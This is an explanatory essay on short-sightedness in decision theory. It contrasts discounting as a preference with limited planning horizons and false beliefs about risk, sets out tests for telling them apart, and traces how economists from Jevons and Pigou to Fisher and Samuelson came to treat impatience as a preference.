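# Short-sightedness as a choice of objective, not a limit on reasoning

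## What does it mean for an agent to be short-sighted?

In the theory of choice, an agent is short-sighted, or myopic, when it gives up larger later benefits to get smaller ones sooner. An agent here is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The term "myopia" describes this behaviour whatever its cause. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether short-sighted behaviour is a mistake, and much of their disagreement is about what causes it.

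Two agents can each have 10 units of some good now, or wait and have 16 units two periods later (a period may be a day, a year or a move in a game). Both take the 10. The first, a discounter, foresees the 16 but multiplies the value of anything by 0.7 for each period of delay. The 16 is therefore worth 16 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 7.84 to it, less than the 10. The second, a one-step planner, values all times equally and would rather have the 16. But it looks only one step ahead when it chooses, so it doesn't foresee the 16, which is two steps away.

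Measured by each agent's own standard, the choice leaves the discounter 2.16 better off and the one-step planner 6 worse off. An observer who sees only this choice cannot tell which agent is which without further tests.

### Weights on later outcomes

Economists use a number, called utility, to describe what an agent wants. *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (Callender, 2021) explains that on the modern view, one outcome has more utility for you than another if you prefer it, whether or not you would enjoy it more. In the example, one unit of the good gives one unit of utility at the time it arrives.

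An agent's objective is the overall quantity it tries to maximize. When outcomes fall at different times, the agent needs a way to combine utility now with utility later. The discount function D(t) gives the weight the agent now places on a unit of utility that arrives after t periods, with D(0) = 1. Callender compares it to an exchange rate between times. In his example, Homer will give up a donut today only for two donuts tomorrow, so D(1) = 0.5. If Homer has two donuts, eating both today is worth 2 to him, eating one on each day is worth 1.5, and saving both for tomorrow is worth 1.

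Homer's terms for tomorrow do not fix his terms for the day after. In exponential discounting, the form that economists use most, they do, because the weight shrinks by the same proportion in every period: D(t) = δ^t. The constant δ is the discount factor. A δ of 1 is full patience and a δ of 0 is concern for the present only. If Homer discounts exponentially, a donut in two days is worth a quarter of a donut today. The value of a whole stream of outcomes is then

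V = Σ δ^t u_t

where u_t is the utility that arrives t periods from now and the sum runs over all the periods that the agent's objective covers. For the discounter, taking the 10 gives V = 10, and waiting gives V = 0 + 0 + 0.49 × 16 = 7.84. Raise δ and the choice flips at the point where 16δ² equals 10, which is a discount factor of about 0.79. An agent just above that line waits and an agent just below it does not, so the discounter is simply an agent some way below the line.

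This is the discounted-utility model, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write it with a discount rate ρ, where the discount factor δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a discount factor of 0.7 is a discount rate of about 43 per cent per period. An impatient agent has a low discount factor and a high discount rate. Under the model, two lives with the same discounted sum of utility count as equally good, even if utility is level in one and swings between highs and lows in the other.

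Frederick and colleagues also distinguish "time discounting" from "time preference". Time discounting covers any reason to care less about a future consequence, including doubt that it will happen and the prospect that one's tastes will change. Time preference is only the preference for immediate utility over delayed utility. Philosophers often add the word "pure". A pure time preference is a preference for a benefit at one time over the same benefit at another, merely because of when it comes. The discounter has a pure time preference. It does not doubt that the 16 will arrive or expect to enjoy it any less. It has a short-sighted objective, one that gives later outcomes less weight, or none, because they are later.

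### Limits on looking ahead

An agent's planning horizon is the number of steps ahead it looks when it chooses. The one-step planner has a short horizon of one step, so its planning doesn't reach the 16, even though its objective counts the 16 in full.

Short horizons are often unavoidable, because possibilities multiply with every step. An agent with ten options at each step has ten options to compare if it looks one step ahead, and a million sequences if it looks six steps ahead. Herbert Simon, the economist and cognitive psychologist who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, illustrated this with chess. He wrote that playing by exhaustive calculation would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

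Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of information, computing power or time. Simon wanted it to replace the "economic man" of standard theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this man as knowing all his options, foreseeing their consequences perfectly and being able to work out which is best. Real decision-makers take shortcuts, such as satisficing, which Simon made famous. A satisficer goes through the options and takes the first one that meets a standard set in advance.

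Whether an agent that takes such short cuts is rational depends on what "rational" means, and Simon (1976), in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, distinguished two meanings. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" in the agent's circumstances. His example is the problem of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. Once the goal, the prices and the contents of the foods are fixed, there is one right answer, regardless of who looks for it or how. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so the method matters. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through many cities cannot compare every route, and neither can any computer once the list of cities is long, but he can use an efficient procedure for finding a good one. Expert chess players are in the same position,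 and the studies Simon cites found that they seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move.

Simon's distinction between substantive and procedural rationality separates the two agents fairly well. A choice is substantively rational if it best serves the agent's given goals. Under the discounter's goal, the 16 is worth only 7.84, so taking the 10 is the one right answer. The one-step planner's goal counts the 16 in full, so its choice of the 10 is substantively irrational. That choice may still be procedurally rational if looking one step ahead is a sensible way to choose for an agent with its abilities.

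"Sensible" is vague, and later writers have tried to make it exact. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian (1995) pointed out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that working out how much to deliberate is itself deliberation, and may be harder than the original problem. They therefore judged whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better in the same environment. Some program always meets this standard, whereas the machine may be unable to run any program that is perfectly rational.

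Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, carry the idea over to human minds. Among the rules of thumb that a given brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

E[u(result)] − E[cost of thinking]

where E stands for the expected, or average, value. The cost is what the agent forgoes elsewhere by spending time and attention here. People do not have to solve this equation each time they choose, in their view, because evolution and learning have mostly done so already.

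The equation gives a definite way to judge the one-step planner. Looking a second step ahead would have gained it 6 units in this choice, but it could not know that before it looked. Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how often it helps. Suppose that one choice in ten hides a gain of 6 at two steps and the other nine hide nothing. The second step then gains 0.6 units per choice on average. If the time and effort it takes are worth more than that, an agent that stops at one step is making the best use of what it has, even though it sometimes misses the 16.

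These accounts penalise thinking, but they don't penalise a reward for coming late. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), for example, describes resource-rational analysis as placing the cost of cognitive resources in the agent's utility function. Even with this term included, the agent's short-sightedness comes from a limit on its reasoning. If the one-step planner were shown the 16 without having to think further ahead, its objective would favour waiting. Showing the 16 to the discounter would change nothing, because the discounter already takes it into account.

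### Three sources of the same behaviour

A third kind of agent takes the 10 because of what it believes about its circumstances. It values all times equally and looks as far ahead as it likes, but believes that the offer has a 30 per cent chance of lapsing in each period. On that belief, the 16 has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of arriving, so its expected value is 7.84, the same figure as the discounter's. If the belief is true, taking the 10 is sensible for an agent that wants as much as it can expect to get.

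Short-sighted behaviour can come from what an agent values, what it believes about its circumstances, or what it can compute. In people it probably comes from a mixture of these. The economist William Stanley Jevons separated the first two in a formula of 1871. As Callender sets it out, the formula has one term for the utility of a future good, another for its probability, and a third for the fraction by which a person discounts future utility against present utility.

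Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give all three sources a place in one equation. They wanted to know how well a robot could infer people's goals from flawed behaviour, so they simulated people with various flaws. Their starting point is the Bellman update, a standard way for computers to plan:

V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′) × [r + γV(s′)]

The value of a situation s is the average result of taking the best available action, where the result is the immediate reward r plus the value of the next situation s′ scaled down by γ. P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The factor γ is the computing name for δ, which Chan and colleagues confusingly call a discount rate. Each repetition of the update includes one more step of the future.

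A simulated person with a lowered γ is a discounter. One that performs only h repetitions, for some small h, has a short planning horizon, and h = 1 covers only the immediate reward. One with the wrong probabilities in place of P has false beliefs, such as excessive optimism.

Chan and colleagues describe the agent with only h repetitions as one that "cares equally about rewards for a horizon h" and gives no weight to anything afterwards. This describes what looks like a limit on computing as if it were a matter of values. The two are easy to confuse because a discount function that equals 1 up to some date and 0 from then on produces the same choices in this model as a search that stops at that date. A cut-off in a model therefore does not by itself show which of the two someone has modelled. The difference is whether the agent's own objective counts what lies beyond the cut-off. The one-step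 planner's objective does count it. An agent with a cut-off in its objective could understand the 16 completely and still be indifferent to it.

### Three senses of "rational"

Chan and colleagues call a simulated person irrational if the person's plan can earn less than the best plan, and they measure "best" with the environment's discount factor, γ. This definition makes someone who sincerely cares less about later rewards irrational from the start. The convention is reasonable for an engineering problem, but it assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a short-sighted objective can be rational. The word "rational" has at least three meanings, which give different answers to that question.

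In decision theory, "rational" often means only having consistent preferences. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The discounter meets this standard. If it is also offered 12 units after one period, it values them at 8.4, between the 10 now and the 16 later, and it can rank any other dated amounts in the same way. An agent with a δ of 0.2 could do the same. Callender reports that theorists of rational choice usually treat a high discount rate as the agent's own business and criticize only inconsistent preferences. However, the usual axioms apply to preferences at a single moment. Requiring an agent to keep the same ranking as time passes is a further and more contentious demand, and some short-sighted objectives do not meet it. The one-step planner has consistent preferences but failed to act on them.

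A second meaning is choosing good means to one's ends, which philosophers call instrumental rationality. The discounter is rational in this sense too, since taking the 10 is the best means to its end. The one-step planner is a harder case. Taking the 10 was a poor way to get the most utility over time, but the agent didn't know that waiting was better. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* discusses, treats the failure to take what one believes to be the means to one's end as a kind of incoherence, and the one-step planner is not incoherent in that way. An objective can itself be a means, if an agent that cares about one thing would do better at it by aiming at another. A short-sighted objective may therefore be good or bad to adopt, depending on the further end it serves.

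The remaining sense concerns whether the ends themselves are reasonable, and it reverses the verdicts on the two agents. The one-step planner aims for as much utility as possible, with all times counting alike, and even the sternest critics of discounting accept that end. They object to the discounter's end. Philosophers sometimes call this standard "substantive" too, which can be confused with Simon's use of the word. *Rational Powers in Action I* (2021), for example, uses "substantive practical rationality" for the principles by which a rational agent chooses a conception of the good life, whereas Simon's substantive rationality applies only once the agent has its goals.

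Not everyone accepts that such a standard exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), some have argued that taking suitable means to one's ends is the whole of practical rationality. If they are right, nobody can fault the discounter for counting 16 as 7.84, any more than for preferring tea to coffee. Otherwise, the discounter needs to explain why a delay of two periods alone should roughly halve a benefit's weight.

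## How can short-sighted values be told apart from short-sighted planning?

The discounter and the one-step planner both take 10 units now instead of waiting two periods for 16. An observer has to change the options and see which agent chooses differently to tell them apart.

If the observer lets both agents look two steps ahead, or tells them about the 16, only the one-step planner switches to waiting, because the discounter had already taken the 16 into account.

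Now suppose the observer leaves the agents' foresight unchanged and raises the later reward from 16 to 25. The discounter values the 25 at 25 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 12.25, which is more than 10, so it waits. It would wait for any later reward above 10 ÷ 0.49, or about 20.4 units. The one-step planner still takes the 10 because it does not consider rewards two steps away, however large they are.

Some changes affect both agents' choices in the same way, so they don't help tell the agents apart. If the 16 came after one period instead of two, both agents would wait for it, because the discounter would value it at 11.2 and the one-step planner would be able to see it.

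### What the tests assume

These examples suggest three tests for an agent that acts short-sightedly, though each can mislead. More computation or more information should change the agent's behaviour if its planning is limited, and a larger delayed reward should change it if the agent discounts the future.

Extra computation makes no difference until the agent can see as far as the reward. If the reward is five steps away and the agent's horizon grows from one step to three, the agent will not switch, even though poor planning is the whole cause of its behaviour. Looking a little further can even leave an agent worse off. *Preference at First Sight* (Liu, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who chooses left or right twice. Her favourite outcome is right-right, followed by left-left, right-left and left-right. At the start she can see only left-right and right-left, so she goes right, then finds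 that right-right is available and takes it. Had she also seen left-left at the start, she would have gone left and got her second choice. The test is therefore most reliable when the agent can search the whole problem.

Giving the agent extra information is a reliable test only if the agent believes it and infers no more from it than the observer intends. The agent that gives the offer a 30 per cent chance of lapsing in each period already knows about the 16, so hearing about it changes nothing. But if the announcement sounds like a guarantee, this agent will wait, and the observer will mistake it for a limited planner.

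Raising the reward works as a test only if the agent has a use for the extra units. Someone offered 25 sandwiches instead of 16 may not care about the last nine. The increase also has to be large enough. A discounter with a δ of 0.5 would need more than 40 units, and one with a δ of 0.1 more than 1,000, so refusing 25 does not prove that an agent failed to see it. The test also doesn't separate the discounter from the doubtful agent, which waits for the 25 too because it expects to get 12.25 on average.

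The tests work better together. The table below also includes an agent whose objective gives no weight to anything more than one period away.

| Agent | Sees or hears of the 16 | Gets a guarantee that the 16 will arrive | Later reward rises to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounter (δ = 0.7) | Takes the 10 | Takes the 10 | Waits |
| One-step planner | Waits | Waits | Takes the 10 |
| Doubtful agent | Takes the 10 | Waits | Waits |
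| Agent with a cut-off in its objective | Takes the 10 | Takes the 10 | Takes the 10 |

Each row has a different pattern, so an observer who runs all the tests can tell these four agents apart. But a discounter with a δ below about 0.63 would match the bottom row, because it values 25 units in two periods at less than 10 now. The observer would have to offer a larger delayed reward to tell the two apart.

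### Two models of short-sightedness

Chan and colleagues simulated people with a lowered discount factor and people who run only h rounds of the Bellman update. For a known stream of rewards u_0, u_1, u_2 and so on, where u_0 comes at once, the two kinds of people maximise:

Lowered discount factor: V = u_0 + δu_1 + δ²u_2 + …

Short horizon: V = u_0 + u_1 + … + u_(h−1)

The immediate reward counts as the first of the h rounds, so the one-step planner, which also sees one period ahead, has h = 2.

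If δ is 0 and h is 1, both formulas reduce to u_0. The two people then make the same choice whatever the rewards are, and their choices could differ only if they had more computation or information.

With other values of δ and h, discounting and a short horizon lead to different choices. A δ of 0.7 gives four successive rewards weights of 1, 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34, while an h of 2 gives them weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The person with the short horizon would therefore wait one period for 11 units rather than take 10 now, but the discounter would take the 10, because she values the later 11 at 7.7. If the larger reward were 1,000 units two periods away, the discounter would wait, because she values it at 490, and the person with the short horizon would take the 10.

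An observer can offer an agent rewards at many delays to find out whether the weights it gives them fall gradually or stop at some date, but not why they stop. Skalse and Abate (2024) even count "bounded planning" as a discount function in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

An observer who misjudges how an agent plans can also misjudge what it wants. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a simulated person crosses a slippery grid of 25 squares that contains a hole, a large reward and a small one. A person who plans fully goes around the hole to the large reward, but one who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the small one, because reaching the large one takes more steps than the plan covers. An observer who assumes that people plan fully, apart from random slips, would conclude that the short-sighted planner wants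 the two rewards about equally.

An observer that confused the two kinds of short-sightedness still estimated the person's rewards better than one that assumed full planning with random slips. This was true both when the observer assumed a low discount factor for a person with a short planning horizon and when it made the reverse mistake. A rough model may therefore be good enough for guessing what somebody wants. It is less useful for deciding how to help them, because a longer planning horizon would get someone with a short horizon more of what they want but would do nothing for someone with a low discount factor.

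### An experiment with discount factors

A researcher can set a computer program's discount factor and planning horizon separately. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) did this in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, using a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that chooses actions to earn numerical rewards. They gave the agent a complete description of its environment, so ignorance of the rules could not affect its choices.

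At each step, the agent could either collect 4 units and return to the start or move along a path that gave nothing until the sixth consecutive step, which gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the 4 units gave a total of 792, while always following the path gave 33,000.

Lamont and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With a factor of 0.4 or less, the agent always took the 4, and with 0.6 or more it always followed the path. At 0.5 it behaved erratically and sometimes switched between the two policies. The agent estimated the value of each plan by sampling possible futures up to ten steps long, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers think these estimates were probably too inaccurate to separate two options of similar value.

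A short calculation supports them. The 1,000 is at most six steps away, so at a factor of 0.5 it is worth at least 1,000 × 0.5⁶ = 15.6, while an endless supply of 4s is worth only 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 8. By its own objective, the agent should have followed the path every time, so turning back for the 4 was always a planning mistake. The mistake is understandable because the search divides all values by 10,000 before comparing them, which shrinks the difference between the two options to well under 0.01.

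More accurate search would presumably have corrected the agent with a discount factor of 0.5, but it would not have helped the agent at 0.1, which values the 1,000 at 0.01 units or less and has 4 units within reach. That agent's 792 was the best result for its objective. An agent with a factor of 1 would also earn 792 if its search stopped after five steps, because it would see only 4s, so the two agents cannot be told apart by their earnings alone.

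### Is limited search a kind of discounting?

Later rewards have no effect on what an agent does if it searches only a few steps ahead, so it can look as if the agent discounts the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Against Discount Rates*, on the web forum LessWrong, distinguishes a discount rate in an agent's "pure preferences" from a "pseudo-discount rate" that comes from inflation, better uses for the money or the risk of catastrophe. Readers later disagreed about where limited search fits in this distinction.

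Some argued that limited search is itself a form of discounting. A weak chess program examines only positions a few moves ahead and scores them with a quick formula. It captures pieces that are bait for a trap and overlooks sacrifices that would give it an advantage later. It plays as if it valued early gains more than later ones, and it becomes more far-sighted with more computing power.

Others replied that the question of what an agent cares about comes before any question of computation. In chess the aim is to win, and a win in 50 moves is as good as a win in 5. The quick formula estimates who will win in the end. The estimate may be bad, but it doesn't give less weight to a late win. On this view, an agent has reason to predict the future only if it cares about it, and it may care a great deal even if it cannot predict it.

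Chess programs complicate this reply a little, because they may prefer a quick checkmate to a slow one even when they have found both. More computation would not remove that preference, so it is part of the program's objective.

In other problems, computation is no obstacle. For example, suppose a go player expects to play for ever and can pay 50 units now for lessons that will raise her winnings by 1 unit a week, starting next week. Over her entire future, the lessons are worth δ ÷ (1 − δ), where δ is her weekly discount factor. They are worth 49 if δ is 0.98, so she should refuse, but 99 if δ is 0.99, so she should accept. Without discounting, their value is infinite. She cannot determine which δ to use by calculating further.

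Those who distinguished how much a planner values later rewards from how far ahead it searches seem to have been right. Calling limited search "discounting" fits the one-step planner's choice of the 10 over the 16, but it wrongly predicts that the planner will keep taking the 10 after it sees the 16.

Another test from the debate checks whether discounting comes from the risk of death. If an agent discounts only because it may not live to enjoy later rewards, it should discount less when its life becomes safer. If its discounting stays the same, the proposer argued, the discounting must be part of its preferences.

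The reply was that any rational agent should respond to a change in risk, even an agent that also has a pure time preference. For example, an agent with a 0.9 chance of surviving each period and a δ of 0.8 discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per period. If its risk of death halves, the factor rises to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. This shows that the agent accounts for danger, but not whether danger is its only reason for discounting.

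The two sides agreed on an improved method, in which an observer works out how much discounting the known risks and other practical considerations would produce, and treats any remainder as pure time preference. In this example, the remainder is the 0.8. The observer must know what the agent believes about the risks, because an agent that overestimates them would appear to have a pure time preference that it lacks.

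### What behaviour leaves open

All these tests assume something about how an agent's values and its planning fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little an observer can learn without such assumptions. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour no matter what R is.

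Taking the 10 therefore fits many pairs besides the discounter and the one-step planner. The agent may want nothing and take the 10 out of fixed habit. It may hate the 10 and always do what it hates most. Or it may be a greedy planner, which considers only its immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else.

A greedy planner, which considers only immediate reward, can also imitate far-sighted behaviour. Someone who never looks ahead, but finds each day of study more rewarding than anything else she could do, would act exactly like a student who works for ten years to become a surgeon.

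Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule these out, silly as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of each pair of planner and rewards by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The silly pairs came out among the simplest, because a program that already contains the agent's behaviour needs very little more to produce them. A realistic account probably takes a much longer program, because it has to specify each of a person's biases and how strong it is. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot be used to tell a person's values from their exact opposite. These results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts are complicated rests on informal arguments.

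More observation does not solve the problem, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, including when somebody shows it the 16. The observer could still call the one-step planner a discounter by saying that news of the 16 changed its values. The information test rules this out only by assuming that the news changes what the agent foresees but not its objective.

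Some uncertainty remains even when the observer knows how the agent plans and discounts. The one-step planner takes the 10 whether the outcome two steps away is worth 16 to it or only 3, so the observer can't tell from this choice whether it would wait if it could see further. More generally, Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly every environment, an agent's behaviour does not determine its rewards precisely enough to predict what it would do under a discount function that gives the next step a different weight.

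### Recovering the difference

To infer values from behaviour, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what somebody might plausibly want and what counts as roughly rational. People make these assumptions all the time, and often make the same ones. If a friend misses a train, people assume that she planned badly, not that she wanted to miss it. People agree less about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies which found that judgements about rationality differ between cultures, and that people can change their judgement after hearing an argument.

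Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman built such assumptions into a statistical procedure in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They defined a limited family of agents that differ in what they want, what they believe, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own changes of mind and how randomly they act. The procedure starts by treating all parameter values within set ranges as equally likely, then calculates how probable the observed choices would be for each agent and shifts its estimates towards the agents that make those choices most probable.

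One example uses a map with two donut shops, a salad bar and a noodle shop. Suppose that Bob passes up the nearer donut shop and eats at a more distant one on the way to the salad bar. If he had wanted a donut from the start, he would have gone to the nearer shop. His route suggests that he set out for a salad and gave in to temptation. This inference depends on which kinds of agents the inference procedure considers. If it considers none with short planning horizons, it will attribute their behaviour to something else, such as steep discounting.

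Short-sightedness can make an agent's values easier to infer when the observer knows how the agent plans. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who wanted to change lanes and who cared about speed to different degrees. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars in much the same way, so an observer could learn almost nothing from their driving about how much they cared about speed. Among drivers who planned three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the rest merged.

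Instead of assuming how an agent plans, a researcher can intervene on its planning. This is easiest with a program, because the researcher can read the discount factor and the search depth from the code, or change one and hold the other fixed. Nobody can do that to a person, but an experimenter can explain the later reward, check that the person understands it and make sure they trust the offer. Someone who still takes the earlier 10 is probably not a limited planner. They may have the discounter's objective, or their circumstances may give them another reason not to wait.

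## How did economists come to treat impatience as a preference?

The discounter takes 10 units now although it knows it could have 16 later. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most economists who wrote about such choices attributed them to a weakness of intellect, imagination or character. By the mid-twentieth century, the standard model of choice over time included impatience as one of the agent's preferences, and economists who used it no longer had to ask whether impatience was a mistake.

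### Impatience as a defect

William Stanley Jevons included a discount for time in his 1871 formula, but he thought a sensible person would not apply it. Suppose someone has two pieces of cake, and on any day the first piece gives 10 units of pleasure and the second gives 6. Eating both today gives 16, while eating one today and one tomorrow gives 20. If there is only an even chance that the cake will last the night, spreading it out gives 10 + 5 = 15 on average, so eating both today is better. The figures are the same if the cake is sure to last but the person counts tomorrow's pleasure at half.

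Jevons accepted uncertainty as a reason for eating both pieces, but not impatience. In a passage that Callender quotes, he wrote that a being "of perfect good sense and foresight" would allow for uncertainty, but that otherwise "time should have no influence". Other economists of the period were more openly moralistic. They blamed impatience for poverty, low saving and large families, and thought it was especially common among the labouring classes.

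The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889), agreed that next year's experiences have "equal claims" to consideration. But he wanted to explain why people pay interest, and his explanation was that they usually value present goods more than the same goods later. He gave three causes: people may need goods more urgently now, they underestimate the future, and they can put goods they already have to more productive use. He also gave three reasons why people underestimate the future.

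| Reason for valuing present goods more | Böhm-Bawerk's illustration | Does the person lack foresight? |
|---|---|---|
| Greater need now | A peasant who has had a bad harvest | No |
| Underestimate: incomplete picture of future wants | Someone who never considers a distant want, so gives it no weight | Yes |
| Underestimate: weak will | A man who spends his salary on payday, knowing that he will suffer for it | No |
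| Underestimate: short and uncertain life | Someone promised a cheque on their hundredth birthday | No |
| More productive use of present goods | A fisherman who borrows fish to eat while he makes a boat and net | No |

A fisherman who borrows to make a boat and net is the clearest case of someone who prefers present goods because he looks ahead. He catches 3 fish a day by hand and could catch 30 with the boat and net, but making them takes a month, and he would have nothing to live on in the meantime. He borrows 90 fish and promises to pay back 180. In the month after he finishes, he catches 900, so he can repay the loan and keep 720. Having 90 fish early was worth more to him than 180 later, even if he cared equally about the present and the future.

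The man who spends his salary also knows what will happen, but he acts against his own judgement of what is best for him. Böhm-Bawerk called this a defect of will, not of knowledge, though he suspected that psychologists might trace it to a weak imagination. Perhaps the man knows about his future hardship but doesn't picture it vividly enough to resist temptation. Böhm-Bawerk also listed the uncertainty of life under "underestimate", which is odd because he thought it sensible to discount an uncertain good in proportion to the risk. Someone with an even chance of living to enjoy 100 units makes no mistake by counting them as 50.

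In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou argued that people prefer the earlier of two equal and certain satisfactions because their "telescopic faculty" is defective, which makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Someone who discounts satisfaction at 5 per cent a year will work for a reward ten years away only if it yields at least 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times as much satisfaction as the same effort would yield now, so he would turn down 160 units in ten years for 100 today. Pigou called the preference for earlier satisfaction "wholly irrational" and concluded that it leaves people with much less satisfaction over time than they could have.

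His evidence was that past pleasures seem to shrink in the same way as future ones. This is rather weak support for a fault in perception, because somebody may remember an old holiday accurately and care less about it than about a recent one. The same could be true of a holiday still to come.

Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher at Cambridge, was just as critical. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weakness of the imagination. But he was working out how much a nation should save, and he seems to have been more relaxed about discounting in his own life. In an earlier after-dinner talk, he said he applied perspective to time, so the eventual death of everything had almost no present value for him. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao has suggested that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal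 discount rate and the paper a public one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023).

A faulty telescope and a weak imagination are limits on an agent, like the one-step planner's short horizon. If Pigou and Ramsey were right about the cause of impatience, people who fully pictured a later pleasure would give it full weight. Their explanations do not apply to the discounter, which has a complete picture of the 16 and still takes the 10.

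### Fisher's many causes

In *The Theory of Interest* (1930), the American economist Irving Fisher wrote that a person's impatience depends partly on the size, timing and risk of their income. He also listed six personal characteristics that affect it: foresight, self-control, habit, expected length of life, concern for other people and fashion. Fisher distinguished foresight, a matter of thinking, from self-control, a matter of will, but he thought that people who lacked one often lacked the other.

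The same degree of impatience could therefore have different causes. In Fisher's example, a child is impatient because he lacks foresight and self-control, a defect that education might correct. A young man without that defect may be just as impatient because he expects a larger income later, so an extra pound matters more to him now than it will then.

Many of Fisher's contemporaries thought that impatience made people poor, but he argued that poverty could also make people impatient. Fisher called this effect "partly rational", as Callender notes, because people have to meet their present needs to stay alive and remain able to cope with the future. If a labourer would starve this week without £1, the promise of £3 next month is no use to him, however much he cares about next month. Fisher also thought the effect was partly irrational, because urgent needs can blind people to later ones.

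The rational part of this impatience does not require a pure time preference, because the labourer takes the £1 for the sake of his future as well as his present. Fisher used "impatience" for any preference for having income sooner, so the term combined a person's values with their circumstances.

Fisher had suggested "impatience" as a more popular name for time preference, but the word led many readers to think, wrongly, that he had overlooked the returns people can earn by investing. According to Lutz, in *Irving Fisher*, Fisher preferred "time preference" as more neutral, because "impatience" implies that people always value present goods more than future ones, though they may not.

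### From satisfaction to preference

Pigou could call impatience a mistake because he distinguished desire from satisfaction. How much people will pay for something shows how strongly they desire it, and they may desire a smaller satisfaction today more than a larger one next year. Other economists were moving away from the concept of satisfaction. In *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892), Fisher had already based utility on observable preferences and decisions, and said that building a theory of psychology was not the economist's job. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto later replaced measurable amounts of utility with a scale of preferences.

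Paul Samuelson applied this approach to choices over time in *A Note on Measurement of Utility* (1937). He wanted to measure how the utility of income changes as a person's income rises, based on how that person spreads spending over time. He used the discounted-utility model, which made a constant discount rate part of the objective. Jevons, by contrast, had treated discounting as something that keeps people from pursuing their objective properly.

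Samuelson used a constant discount rate mainly because it made the mathematics manageable. He offered no psychological explanation of the rate and didn't claim that people ought to discount in this way. Callender points out that Samuelson called several of his own assumptions arbitrary, doubted that economists could learn much from such an "economic man", and disavowed any connection between his concept of utility and welfare. Constant discounting came to be seen as a rule of rational choice later, after Robert Strotz linked it in 1955 to sticking to one's plans.

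The change in the meaning of utility removed the standard by which Pigou had judged impatience. If the discounter's 10 and 16 are amounts of satisfaction, Pigou can call the discounter's desires mistaken, because they rank the 10 first, by 10 to 7.84, even though the 16 would bring more satisfaction. On the newer view, the 10 has more value for the discounter because the discounter prefers it, and there is no separate ranking for this preference to contradict. Samuelson's formula still includes the 16, but only to help describe the discounter's choices, not to measure satisfaction.

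Economists who took preferences as given had therefore adopted a theory in which nobody could state Pigou's objection, without showing that impatience is rational. Applied strictly, the theory also hides mistakes that everyone would recognise. An economist who infers preferences from choices alone must say that the one-step planner prefers the 10, even though its search doesn't reach the 16.

Pigou did not accept the change. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he still used "utility" to mean satisfaction and still held that people can desire things that do not satisfy them.

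### Why endless streams cause trouble

Economists also found a technical reason for discounting, which comes from adding up utility over a future that never ends. Compare two streams of utility:

A: 1, 1, 1, 1, …

B: 2, 2, 2, 2, …

B is better in every period, but both streams have an infinite sum. HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* explains that infinite totals cannot be compared, so an agent that tries to maximise the sum may have no best option. A discount factor δ below 1 makes both sums finite, so they can be compared. If δ is 0.9, A is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 and B is worth 20.

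Ramsey faced this difficulty in 1928, because he assumed his nation would last for ever and refused to discount. He therefore measured how far each plan falls short of the highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. Suppose Bliss is 8 units per period. A plan that gives 5, 6, 7 and then 8 for ever falls short by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A plan that gives 4, 7 and then 8 for ever falls short by only 4 + 1 = 5, so it is better, even though its first period is worse. Both shortfalls are finite, and a unit of utility counts the same whenever it arrives.

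The method led Ramsey to recommend a great deal of saving. In his example, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

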